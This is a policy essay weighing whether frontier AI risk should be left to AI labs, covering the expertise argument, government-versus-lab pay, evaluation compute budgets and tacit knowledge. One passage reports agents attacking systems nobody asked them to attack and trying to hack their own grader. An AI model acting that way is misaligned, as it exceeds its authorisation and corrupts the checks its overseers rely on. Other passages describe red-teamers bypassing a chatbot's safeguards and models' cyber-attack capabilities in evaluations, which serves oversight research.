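# Scarce technical expertise as the argument for leaving frontier AI risk with the labs

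## The argument that only AI companies can judge frontier risk

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, including any not yet available to the public. The few companies that develop these models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are usually called labs. Some of the labs' leaders warn of serious dangers, including that the models may help people carry out cyberattacks or build biological weapons, and that developers may lose control of them. Somebody therefore has to have the final say on whether to train a given model, and whether to release, restrict or withdraw it. The labs have had the final say for most of the technology's short history, and governments, researchers and the labs disagree about whether they should keep it.

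One argument for leaving frontier AI risk with the labs is that outsiders lack the knowledge to judge it. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google and former chair of the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, made this argument on NBC's *Meet the Press* in May 2023. Asked about guardrails, he said he would "much rather have the current companies define reasonable boundaries". Al-Sibai quotes his reason in *Ex-Google CEO Says We Should Trust AI Industry to Self-Regulate*: "there's no way a non-industry person can understand what is possible". He added, "There's no one in the government who could get it right."

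Schmidt did want some limits. Hetzner reports in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt tells government to leave A.I. regulation* that he hoped for an agreement among the "key players" to avoid a race to the bottom, in which companies cut corners on safety to keep up with each other. He objected to early government rules, which he thought always come out too restrictive. He did not speak for the whole industry. Semafor contrasted his view that month with the tone of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Sundar Pichai, who runs Google. Pichai wanted governments to write policies that anticipate the harms.

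### The argument in four steps

A remark in a television interview is an easy target, and "no one in the government" was probably too strong even in 2023. The reasoning behind it deserves a more careful statement. Call it the expertise argument:

1. The labs have what it takes to judge and reduce the risk. They employ the talent, meaning the few people who have built such models. They own or rent the compute, which is the computing power that training, running and testing a model requires. They have tacit knowledge, the know-how that people pick up by doing a job alongside others and that written documents convey badly. And they have an inside view of their own models: the training data, the failed experiments, the records of what users do.
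2. Governments lack these things and cannot get them in time. In other words they are short of state capacity, a government's ability to carry out a task with its own people, money, tools and legal powers. By the time a new agency has found its staff, the models it was meant to study are out of date.
3. A badly informed decision-maker does harm. It forbids things that are safe, misses things that are dangerous, and ties up safety staff in paperwork.
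4. So the labs should keep the final say.

The first two steps are factual claims that may hold in one country and year but not in another. Step 3 is more general, and its best defence comes from Dario Amodei, who rejects the conclusion. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he grants that regulators often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, and that their rules are therefore often both burdensome and ineffective. He credits the point about information to the economist Friedrich Hayek. He adds the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that the effects of a technology are hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily.

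Amodei, who runs Anthropic, applies both points to his own company's history. In 2023 and 2024 Anthropic already expected that AI might one day help someone make a biological weapon, but it did not know what form the danger would take or how best to test for it. A law written then might well have created pointless duties and missed the real risk. So Anthropic backed transparency laws, which make labs disclose their safety procedures and tests and report serious incidents, and put off the question of stricter rules until there was better evidence. This is a respectable position. However capable civil servants are, a detailed rule about a danger that nobody yet knows how to measure would penalize labs on the basis of a guess.

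The argument also weakens as the risks become clearer. By June 2026 Amodei thought they were clear enough for binding regulation, and he argued that AI can go from a toy to something that outperforms experts in the several years Congress can take to act. Government's slowness had been a reason to hold back while the dangers were vague, but it was now a reason to start building its capacity early.

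Even if the first three steps are true, step 4 still depends on a premise Schmidt left unstated, that the labs will use what they know to benefit people outside the company. This premise has some support. Some commenters to California's working group on frontier AI pointed out in 2025 that labs publish safety reports, invite outsiders to attack their models and write frameworks for handling dangerous capabilities, which makes them more cooperative than the tobacco and fossil-fuel companies critics compare them with.

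In a January 2026 passage reproduced in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Amodei himself ranks AI companies as a tier of risk in their own right, just after authoritarian governments. One of his reasons is that they have "the greatest expertise on how to use those models", the same expertise that step 1 presents as a qualification.

### Judging, reducing and deciding

The expertise argument also treats three jobs as one: judging how large a risk is, reducing it, and deciding how much of it to accept. To see how they differ, suppose a lab has trained a model that may help an attacker break into software that hospitals use.

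Judging the risk starts with an evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Engineers might have the model search copies of the hospital software for flaws and count how many it finds. They have to know how to get the best performance out of it, because a clumsy test makes a dangerous model look harmless. The labs are good at this. But the count does not measure how much worse off the hospitals are. That depends on how many of them run the vulnerable version, how fast they install fixes, which criminal gangs or foreign services want to get in, and what tools those groups already have. Hospital technicians know some of this and intelligence agencies know some, but the lab knows little of it.

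Reducing the risk is an engineering task. The lab can train the model to refuse certain requests, filter its output, check who its customers are, guard the model against theft, or give defenders a head start of some weeks before the general release. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the chance of misuse depends on what safeguards the developers put in place and how they test them. For this task, the first step of the expertise argument looks right, because nobody can do most of the work without the lab. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, are an important exception, because users can strip out the safeguards and the lab cannot recall the copies.

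Some risk remains after testing and safeguards, and somebody has to decide whether to accept it. Suppose the best estimate is that a model will lead to one extra serious break-in to a hospital's computer systems each year, but will also help defenders find and fix hundreds of flaws and earn the lab a good deal of revenue. Further testing of the model won't settle whether that trade is fair. That depends on who bears the loss and who gains, what patients would agree to if asked, and what the law allows a company to impose on strangers. A lab's engineers have no special knowledge of these matters, and their employer has a large stake in the outcome.

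Defenders of the labs can reasonably reply that assessing the technical evidence and deciding what to do about it are hard to separate in practice. An official who cannot check a report depends on whoever wrote it, so she will either approve everything or block things at random. This seems correct as far as it goes, and it means that a government with no technical staff could not usefully hold the final say. But the government needs only enough skill to question the evidence, which is much less than the skill needed to build the model. The dispute depends mainly on how much less, which is an empirical question.

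Amodei's June 2026 essay proposes separating the job of building safeguards from the jobs of testing models and deciding on their release, on the model of the Federal Aviation Administration, the US aircraft regulator. Labs would go on building the safeguards. A qualified third party would test every model above a compute threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The tester could be a government agency or a private body working under government inspection. The government could then block a release if the assessment showed an unacceptable risk, with protections against political favouritism. The design shows that the final decision need not rest with whoever knows the model best, though whether any state has the people to run such a system is a separate problem.

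The first question in any particular case is therefore whether the expertise was really missing. Even if it was, the government might have been able to hire or borrow it in time, and its absence might not have justified leaving the decision with the company.

### Who accepts which step

Doubts about government competence are common among both supporters and opponents of regulation. In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California asked three scholars to advise the state on governing AI. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), summarises more than 60 public responses to its draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter of them. Several respondents questioned whether the state had the technical expertise to regulate AI, and pointed to its record with earlier digital technology. Others warned,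 in nearly the same words as step 3, that with the state's existing capacity, attempts at guardrails might fail or even backfire.

Commenters who doubted the state's expertise also described ways to improve it, and many who feared that regulation could backfire asked for flexible rules. Only "a few" doubted that meaningful oversight was viable at all. The summary doesn't name the commenters, so we can't tell whether those few worked for labs, and people who answer a call for comments aren't a representative sample. Still, the comments show that people can accept the argument's premises without concluding that frontier risk should be left to the labs. The working group itself advised "trust but verify", which meant using the industry's expertise while setting up independent checks on its safety claims.

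David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal and a critic of the labs, told a Canadian parliamentary committee that there was a "huge imbalance" in talent between the companies and government, and that correcting it would take a lengthy process, according to testimony on openparliament.ca. That is close to step 2. But in his account, the first step towards a similar level of competence in government is to hold the companies more accountable and regulate them more seriously, so regulation would begin before government has the experts it needs.

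Krueger attributed the imbalance partly to pay. The labs can offer far higher salaries because investors are betting that they will build systems able to take over most human work. He did not explain how this relates to regulation, but the natural reading is that light rules help keep the bet attractive. If so, the talent gap is partly a result of the policy it is used to defend. That is plausible, though stricter rules might not lower salaries much while investors still expect trillions.

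Krueger's other explanation is secrecy, for which the evidence is firmer. He said that about five years earlier, the companies published most of their research, so researchers elsewhere understood how the most advanced systems worked and could help check them for safety. The companies have since largely stopped. Krueger wants independent experts to see what data and methods a lab used to develop a model, and how it monitors use after release. Training experts takes years, but the labs could share their inside knowledge right away, and a law could require them to. Outsiders' ignorance of a model's training data is a poor reason to exclude them when the lab is withholding that data.

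Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, challenged the unspoken premise about motives in October 2023, a week before he hosted an international summit on AI safety. In *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) observed that the only people testing the safety of AI were the organisations developing it. He said they did not always fully understand what their models might become capable of, and were competing to build the best models fastest. He concluded that the country should not rely on them "marking their own homework". He also argued that only governments can properly assess risks to national security. This is a claim about judging risk, and the hospital example supports it, since a lab cannot see what an intelligence service sees. His other reason, that only nation states have the "power and legitimacy" to keep their people safe, is a claim about deciding what to do.

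Experience in a more ordinary area of AI policy offers some support for the worry about companies assessing themselves. Bommasani and colleagues conclude from an earlier AI policy in New York that when each company decides whether a rule applies to it, a great many may decide that it doesn't, and the rule achieves little.

Sunak did not follow his reasoning all the way. He said Britain's answer was "not to rush to regulate", and repeated step 3 by asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. He offered instead to build the government's knowledge, through £100 million for a government taskforce and a new AI Safety Institute, which has since become the AI Security Institute (AISI). (The US Commerce Department later got its own testing centre, and the European Commission got an AI Office to enforce the EU's rules on general-purpose models.) The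 British testers would depend on what Sunak called "privileged access", granted by the companies. Access before a model's release is called pre-deployment access, and without a law the lab can refuse it. In a reaction published by the Science Media Centre, one expert complained that Sunak had said firms should not mark their own homework and then seemed content to let them carry on. The complaint is fair about 2023 but a little hard on the strategy, since a government that believes step 3 has good reason to learn first and legislate afterwards, provided that it does eventually legislate.

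*Pacing the Frontier*, a statement signed by 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies in July 2026, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the speed of automated AI research. The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. The argument for leaving risk with the labs relies on the expertise of these people, yet they asked for state action. The reason they gave was that each company is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone, which has little to do with who understands the risk. A lab may judge the danger correctly and still not act on its judgement, because it controls only its own models and its rivals would pass it.

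In September, Amodei (2026) raised two concerns in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was that AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI, which could outrun anyone's ability to control it. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Nobody was hurt and the damage was minimal, but Amodei reported similar, less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic. Such episodes weaken step 1, because the labs may well understand their models better than anyone else and still not understand them well enough.

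First, under his plan, labs would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. These evaluators are organisations, neither labs nor governments, that test models or audit labs. Anthropic immediately committed to this and called on governments to require it of other labs. Second, labs in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits to the pace of progress, with government support where such agreements are legally difficult. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Much of the plan is addressed to companies and leaves them a large part in setting the pace, but a lab head who believed that labs alone should have the final say would have had no reason to ask for a government role. White, in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, reports that other major developers backed him, while policymakers'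 reactions were mixed.

Dave Karpf, a critic of the industry, responded that Amodei was still asking the public to trust the labs. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf grants that Amodei is sincere but objects that Amodei's proposals all happen to benefit Anthropic. Banks accept supervisors working in their offices because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without that force, Karpf expects regulatory capture, in which an overseer comes to serve the industry it oversees.

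Karpf goes too far in describing this as a plan for the industry to regulate itself, because Amodei's June essay had asked for the government to have the power to block releases, including Anthropic's. But a narrower worry remains, because expertise gives the labs influence over what the rules say even after they have conceded that there should be rules. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, pointed to an example within weeks. His article *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough* (Wheeler, 2026) argues that the accord between the White House and the AI companies lets those companies define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

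Schmidt has since changed his position. Five months after the NBC interview, the Harvard Gazette (2023) paraphrased him as saying in a talk that governments would need to lead the way with regulations, though they would find it hard to foresee every misuse, especially of open models. He was more explicit in February 2025, when he said in the BBC's *Ex-Google boss fears for AI 'Bin Laden scenario'* that governments needed to understand what the companies were doing and "keep their eye on us". He denied wanting the companies to act without oversight, saying "we think it should be regulated", but still warned against regulating too much. InternetUA's *Штучний інтелект змінить усе* (2026), a Ukrainian article based on an interview he gave that year, is scathing about European rules, but it mixes his words with its own and does not discuss who should oversee the labs. The BBC interview suggests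 that Schmidt has given up step 4 and kept a milder version of step 3. He also now expects governments to have the understanding that in 2023 he thought no outsider could have.

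## The pay gap between governments and AI companies

The size of the pay gap between the labs and governments depends on which figures one compares. Advertised salaries leave out company stock, which can be worth more than the salary, and the famous offers of 2025 went to very few people.

### What governments pay

Staff below the senior leadership at the AI Security Institute (AISI) can earn up to £145,000 a year, or about $195,000, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times article. AISI reaches that figure by adding a supplement to the ordinary civil-service salary. Its August 2026 job advertisement, *Technical Programme Manager, Cyber & Autonomous Systems*, offers £65,000 to £145,000, with the top salary made up of a £74,605 base and a £70,395 "technical allowance". AISI also pays 28.97% of the base into a pension,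 or about £21,600 at the top salary.

The American ceiling is almost the same. Most white-collar federal employees are on the General Schedule, a table of grades and steps that stops at $197,200 in 2026. In the NRC's *General Grade Salary Table 2026-DFW* (2026), which covers Dallas, the last three steps of the highest grade all pay that amount, so long-serving staff at that grade stop getting raises. CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's testing centre, has a little more freedom. When it was still called CAISI, it advertised technical posts under a separate performance-pay system run by its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). But that system doesn't seem to pay above the cap either, as NIST's *AI Research Scientist, Applied Systems* (2026) offered between $121,785 and $197,200.

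A special federal pay scale for senior scientific posts goes up to $228,000, according to *Salary Table No. 2026-SL/ST* (2026) from OPM, the government's personnel office. That is less than the $253,100 set for cabinet secretaries, and either salary would be modest at an AI lab.

The EU pays the least. Its AI Office hires technology specialists as contract agents in "function group IV". Basic pay in that group ranges from €4,449 to €8,250 a month, according to *Remuneration* (2025) from Fusion for Energy, another EU body that uses the same scale. Under the grading rules in the European Defence Agency's *Remuneration* (2025), someone with between five and 17 years of experience enters at the second-lowest of the six grades. If the AI Office does the same, an engineer with ten years of experience would start at about €60,400 a year.

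Allowances and light taxation make the EU AI Office's pay better than it looks. In 2024, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring* put take-home pay at about €4,670 a month for a specialist with more than five years' experience who moved to Brussels with a partner, and at €6,170 if they also had two small children. In Transformer's 2025 article *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*, Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament, said these would be good salaries in almost any other sector but "they don't compete" with what AI experts can earn. Part of the gap is between Europe and America, since European technology companies also pay much less than American ones. But the labs recruit internationally, and a Brussels official with the right skills can move.

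### What the labs pay

Anthropic advertised for a researcher in alignment, the work of making models behave as their developers intend, at a base salary of $315,000 to $340,000 plus equity. By June 2026, the figure in Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment* (2026) was $350,000. Specialists in interpretability, who study what goes on inside a model, can earn more. The range in Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Interpretability* was $350,000 to $850,000.

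Those salaries are from a leading lab. On Fast AI Jobs, a job board that carries listings from AI companies, the median posted salary was $300,000 for research engineers, across 89 postings. For research scientists it was $240,000 across 133 postings, according to the board's copy of Anthropic's *Research Scientist, Life Sciences (Computational)* (2026). The research scientist median is only about a fifth above the US federal pay cap. If salary were the only difference, a government could close much of the gap by asking people to take the kind of pay cut that academics and public lawyers routinely take.

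The comparison changes when stock is included. Anthropic's staff costs were $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to an update to the prospectus for its planned share sale. Kabir (2026), in *Anthropic's employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter*, reports the average as $106,920 per employee per month. Over a year that is nearly $1.3 million, about six and a half times the British or American ceiling. The average covers all staff, and a few very large awards may pull it well above what a typical employee gets. It also measures the cost to the company, much of which is probably stock whose value depends on the share price. Even so, the average cost across all jobs at Anthropic in 2026 was in the seven-figure range that Transformer said in 2025 technical workers at the top companies could easily earn.

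Some offers have made headlines, and Transformer mentions packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars. Kabir describes a researcher whom Meta recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, and who left after a year, in September 2026. No government will match such offers, but they are a poor guide to the price of expertise. Companies make them to a few people who they think can put them ahead of their rivals, and competing with AI companies isn't a regulator's job.

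### What 100 researchers would cost

Suppose a government wants to hire 100 technical researchers. The table below covers only their pay, not pensions, offices or computing. The government figure uses the pay ceiling for everyone, which overstates the public cost because junior staff earn less. The figure for the top of the market is based on the assumption that a $1 billion package covers four years.

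AISI has £360 million (about $480 million) in government funding, according to The Star. The article gives no period for that sum, so the table's figure of $96 million a year is based on an assumed five years. CAISSI was due to receive about $10 million in 2026.

| Pay level | Per person, per year | 100 researchers | Compared with AISI's $96 million | Compared with CAISSI's $10 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
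| US federal ceiling | $197,200 | $19.7 million | about a fifth | twice as much |
| Advertised Anthropic salary, no stock | $350,000 | $35 million | over a third | 3.5 times |
| Average Anthropic staff cost | $1.28 million | $128 million | 1.3 times | 13 times |
| Top of the market | $250 million | $25 billion | 260 times | 2,500 times |

Paying all 100 an Anthropic salary without the stock would cost roughly $15 million a year more than paying them the federal maximum, a trivial amount for the United States or Britain. Even matching Anthropic's average staff cost would cost $128 million, about what the company spends on its own employees in a week. A legislature might reasonably refuse to pay public servants that much, but either country could afford it.

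CAISI's budget limits its hiring more than the federal pay cap does. With $10 million, the centre could pay about 50 people at the cap, with nothing left for other expenses. If Congress lifted the cap but kept the budget the same, the centre could afford 28 people at $350,000 each. AISI, whose pay ceiling is within about 1% of the American one, is larger and far better funded. Local wages may make it easier to compete for staff in London than in the United States, but the two ceilings are too close to explain much of the difference.

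One person who has trained a frontier model may know things that 100 capable engineers do not, so a defender of the expertise argument could object to comparing headcounts. This objection is plausible for building models but less convincing for testing them. AISI's red team, which attacks models to find their weaknesses, is led by Xander Davies, a 25-year-old who joined the institute after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. The Star reports that his team bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking tips from it. People on government salaries had found a weakness that the lab's own staff had either missed or failed to fix. Breaking safeguards is only one part of judging risk, though, and success at it doesn't prove that the same team could assess whether a model might escape its developers' control.

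### Pay rules, slow hiring and politics

Money is therefore a smaller obstacle than the salary figures suggest, at least for a government willing to spend it. Pay rules are harder to get around. Britain got around its rules with the technical allowance, which nearly doubles the base salary at the top level. A US agency can't simply do the same, because the General Schedule cap is set in federal statute. Legislators may also find it hard to defend to voters a researcher's salary of $350,000, almost $100,000 more than a cabinet secretary earns. András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, told Transformer that the EU's rigid pay scales leave little room to lure people from the private sector.

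Slow hiring loses candidates who would have accepted the pay. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, told Transformer that people applying to the AI Office had taken other jobs while they waited. The European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026) describes a procedure that helps explain why. Applicants register in one database and fill in a separate form for another. If the Commission thinks they are a good match, it may invite them to take computer-based tests, but passing doesn't guarantee a job. Applicants also need two EU languages. The first contract lasts one year and can be extended to a maximum of six years. The call, which closed in September 2026, was for about 40 posts spread over 2027, including posts for lawyers and paralegals. Funding for the posts still depended on budget negotiations.

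In 2024, the AI Office asked for at least 15 years of professional experience in its lead scientific adviser, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring a Lead Scientific Advisor for AI* (2024). That looks odd for such a young field, because anyone who met the requirement had started work by 2009, long before the current kind of AI model existed. A suitable candidate could have earned six or seven figures at a leading company, according to the Centre for Future Generations' *The EU AI Office needs top scientific talent, not familiar faces*.

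The US government has dealt with part of the problem of slow hiring. CAISI advertised jobs under "direct-hire authority", which agencies can use when there is a severe shortage of candidates. It lets them skip the usual ranking of applicants and the preference for military veterans.

Citizenship rules and security vetting further limit whom governments can hire. The AI Office can hire only EU citizens, and Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface told Transformer that the pool of European AI talent is very small and that many of its members leave for the United States or for hubs such as London. AISI can hire almost any nationality for technical roles and sponsor their visas, but the standard security clearance usually requires at least two years of recent residence in Britain, and the highest level ten or more, according to the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page. A newly arrived engineer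 might start on unclassified research but, whatever the salary, have to wait years to see the intelligence that makes a government's view of risk different from a lab's.

Higher pay would not give recruits job security either. New recruits at the US centre may have to serve a trial year, after which they lose the job unless an official certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". An opinion article in The Korea Times (2026) describes a broader rule, completed in February 2026, that lets the administration remove protection against dismissal from 50,000 career officials in posts that influence policy. The article warns that a technical employee who found a favoured company's model unsafe could be fired for saying so. It cites no case in which this has happened, and the rule is being challenged in court. But candidates choosing between a lab and the government will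 still consider the risk, and those who want to report unwelcome findings have the most reason to stay away.

### Mission, short tours and ties to the labs

Public bodies can offer some things that labs can't. AISI promises recruits access to several companies' unreleased models, ample compute, the freedom to publish, and research without pressure to ship a product. Lab employees normally see only their own employer's unreleased models. According to The Star, many of AISI's staff have turned down multimillion-dollar packages to do what some of them call a "tour of duty". Ian Hogarth, the investor who co-founded the institute and now chairs it, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining to avoid a conflict of interest, a choice he called "expensive". The company was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for $900 billion by May 2026.

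These accounts cover only people who accepted government jobs, and nobody has counted those who declined because of the salary. The accounts do refute the claim that good people won't work for government pay. It is less certain how many will, and for how long, because a researcher now gives up more in stock for each year at AISI than in 2023.

Experts who join government for a tour of duty also eventually leave. AISI's careers page quotes praise for the institute from Geoffrey Irving and Yarin Gal, whom it lists as its former chief scientist and former research director. Posts at the US centre can run for up to four years without a new competition. Staff who leave take with them much of what they have learned about testing models, and their successors have to learn it again. But some turnover keeps an agency current, because someone who left a lab in 2023 and stayed in government would by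 now have an outdated picture of how the labs work. Not all departures benefit the industry, either. At least two people moved from the AI Office to AISI in 2025, and Friederike Grosse-Holz had moved from AISI to the AI Office.

The more serious objection is that an official who hopes to return to a lab has a reason not to offend it. Irving came from Google DeepMind, and Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, came from OpenAI. Von Knebel argues in *Bridging the Expertise Gap* that the regulated companies' concentration of expertise already invites regulatory capture. Selling shares, as Hogarth did, removes one kind of conflict, and the US centre requires its staff to file financial disclosures every year, but neither measure addresses the hope of a future job. A ban on returning to the industry would, but it would turn a two-year sacrifice into a much longer one, and many of the people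 who now accept a tour would probably refuse.

Some sceptics see this as a reason not to build specialist regulators at all. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) relies on Hayek's point about information, as Amodei does, and also expects large technology companies to capture the rule-making. If he is right, better recruitment would help only a little. Dickinson would instead hold companies accountable through general law, such as the right to sue for harm, with judges adapting it case by case. The lab would then decide whether to release a model and pay for mistakes afterwards. That is reasonable for defamation or fraud, but it offers much less protection against a catastrophe whose costs exceed what any company could pay.

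Worries about divided loyalty also apply to leaving frontier AI risk with the labs. A former lab employee in government may be thinking about her next job, but a current employee depends on the lab for her salary and stock, which together average more than a million dollars a year at Anthropic.

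## Compute and unwritten know-how

A government that hired 100 good researchers would still have to equip them. According to the expertise argument, the labs also have the compute to run frontier models at full strength and the tacit knowledge of how to make them work, neither of which higher public salaries directly provide.

### How the budget changes the result

In a test of hacking skill, the model acts as an agent. It types commands into a computer, reads the output and tries again until it succeeds or the tester stops it. Every step uses tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes, and processing tokens takes compute. The tester has to choose how many tokens to allow. If the limit is too low, a model that was halfway to a solution scores zero, the same as a model that made no progress.

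AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a July 2026 briefing, examines how much this matters. The researchers raised the token limit in stages and recorded how each model's success rate changed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gives the details. In the cyber tests, ten models released between April 2025 and April 2026 attempted 71 "capture the flag" tasks, which require breaking into a system and retrieving a hidden piece of text. Each model had five tries at each task, with up to 50 million tokens per try. When a model's working memory filled up, a summary replaced the older material so that the model could continue.

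The success rates of all ten models were still rising at 50 million tokens. The models could solve about 8% of the tasks only with a token limit above 10 million. A longer exercise called The Last Ones simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. No model finished it with fewer than 30 million tokens.

AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens. A task that a skilled person could finish in a minute takes an agent thousands of tokens, an hour-long task takes millions, and a week-long task takes billions. The fit is loose, and AISI has checked it only for cyber and software tasks. But if it is roughly right, a low token limit cuts off the longest tasks first, and those are the most useful to a government for judging whether a model could carry out a serious attack.

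The number of tokens a tester allows can greatly affect a safety decision. AISI summarises a model's cyber skill as an "80% time horizon", the length of task, measured in human expert time, that the model completes 80% of the time. For the best models, the estimate was roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task and 14 hours with 50 million. Suppose that a law required extra safeguards for any model with a horizon of at least eight hours. A tester who allowed 2.5 million tokens would conclude that the model's horizon had to double twice before the law applied. AISI had earlier estimated, at that same budget, that horizons doubled every 4.7 months, so the tester would expect to have about nine months to prepare. A tester who allowed 50 million tokens would find the same model already well over the limit.

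The budget also changes how fast the field seems to be moving. For models from the past year, AISI found that the trend in horizons was about 60% steeper at the higher budget. If horizons double every 4.7 months at the lower budget, they double about every 2.9 months at the higher one. Over a year, horizons would grow about sixfold at the lower budget and about 17-fold at the higher one.

But extra compute doesn't always help much. McFadyen and colleagues ran six models on five tests from other fields. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the limit from the usual 1 million tokens to 10 million added almost 12 percentage points. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added only 0.3 points. Nearly doubling the limit on one software test also added only 0.3 points, but the usual limit there was already about 16 million.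 A sensible rule from METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests models, is that a plain score is fine when compute hardly affects it, but the measure has to account for compute when it matters a lot.

AISI suspects that extra compute helps most where an agent can check its own work, as in hacking, where it can see whether an attack works. If so, tests that use little compute may be less misleading about biological weapons, because checking an answer there can require a laboratory.

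The high-budget scores could overstate how well models would do in real attacks, because AISI's simulated networks had no defenders fighting back and the models learned for certain whether they had succeeded. But attackers can afford much more than the usual test budget. *Open-weight models*, a page of findings from the research group Epoch AI, reports that in October 2026 a freely downloadable model turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000, so a test capped at $10 could easily miss that ability.

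### What testers can afford

Testing a model with a limit of 50 million tokens per run is fairly cheap, even for an organisation that isn't a lab. In *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, a March 2026 study by AISI and the security company Irregular, runs with that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Five attempts at each of the 96 narrow cyber tasks in AISI's full suite, or 480 runs, would cost $4,800 at the average price and less than $29,000 if every run cost the maximum. Newer models may be more expensive, but even at five times the higher figure, the tokens would cost less than AISI's best-paid technical researcher earns in a year.

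The compute needed rises quickly from there. AISI and Irregular found that each doubling of the token budget adds roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In their example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a 25-fold increase. To gain another 25 points, the tester would have to multiply the budget by 25 again, to 1.25 billion tokens per attempt.

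Budgets of that size are already in use. One recent model used up to a billion tokens in an Epoch AI test that involved rebuilding existing software from scratch. In AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, also from July 2026, a 100-million-token run of Anthropic's Opus 4.6 cost roughly $85. At that rate, 480 runs of a billion tokens each would cost about $408,000, and a public body that tested ten models a year this way would spend about $4 million on tokens. AISI could afford that, but the same spending would take two-fifths of the US testing centre's $10 million.

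Better methods can reduce the compute that testing needs. AISI's *Optimal stopping* presents software that ends a test once further runs would hardly change the estimate. In trials on public tests, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%. The savings will probably be smaller for the most worrying abilities, because the software is designed to collect more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, and a single rare success may be what the tester is looking for.

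Building models takes compute on a different scale. The British government promised AISI priority access to a computing network that includes Isambard-AI, a supercomputer in Bristol with 5,448 AI chips. In October 2025, Anthropic announced a deal with Google for up to a million chips. The chips are of different kinds, but no reasonable adjustment for that would close the gap.

Testers don't need to close that gap, though, or even have their own chips to test a closed model, because the lab runs the model on its machines and charges by the token. They do need time. An agent's later steps depend on its earlier ones, so adding machines can't shorten a long run very much, and AISI says that quick release cycles leave less time for testing. The lab decides when testers get the model, how fast they may use it and when it goes on sale. Testers therefore mostly lack access, which a law could require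 labs to provide.

The labs' advantage is more real for questions that only training can answer, such as whether a model would still have a dangerous skill if its developers had left certain material out of the training data. Outsiders can sometimes study these questions on smaller models. AISI reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of protein-design models worked as a safeguard, but that further training might undo it. Such a result may not apply to a model hundreds of times larger, and a government would need a lot of money or a lab's help to find out.

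### What people know but can't write down

The philosopher Michael Polanyi described tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) by saying that "we can know more than we can tell". One of his examples was riding a bicycle. A cyclist who starts to fall steers into a curve, and Polanyi worked out that, for a given angle of lean, the curvature must be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Few cyclists know this rule, and nobody could learn to ride by reading it.

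Professional scientists have the same difficulty. In a 1974 paper, the sociologist Harry Collins described British laboratories' attempts to copy a new type of gas laser, first built in Canada. He found nobody who had got one working from published articles alone. The successful teams had all been in touch with people who had already built one, and some teams failed despite such contact. This was partly because rival scientists sometimes held things back, but the builders also didn't know everything that made their own lasers work. The length of one electrical lead was critical, and a team whose design happened to have a short lead had no reason to mention it.

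Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi extended the idea to nuclear weapons in a 1995 article. They interviewed designers at the American weapons laboratories, who described a craft that newcomers took years to learn from experienced colleagues. The history of other countries' bomb programs seemed to support this. Soviet spies had obtained a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb, and British scientists had helped build it, yet both countries took longer to build their own than the Manhattan Project took to build the first. MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that if the designers retired without training successors, the world could to some extent "uninvent" the bomb.

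Frontier AI plausibly involves a similar craft. Somebody has to judge which small experiments will predict the behaviour of a large model, or whether a training run that looks odd after three weeks will recover. Papers rarely explain how to make these judgements. But Britain and the Soviet Union still built the bomb, and British physicists still built their lasers. In these cases, tacit knowledge delayed serious competitors by a few years at most.

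### How fast rivals catch up

How far other companies' open-weight models lag behind the leading labs' models is one measure of how long the labs' know-how takes to spread. If that know-how were very hard to acquire, the open-weight models should be far behind and stay there.

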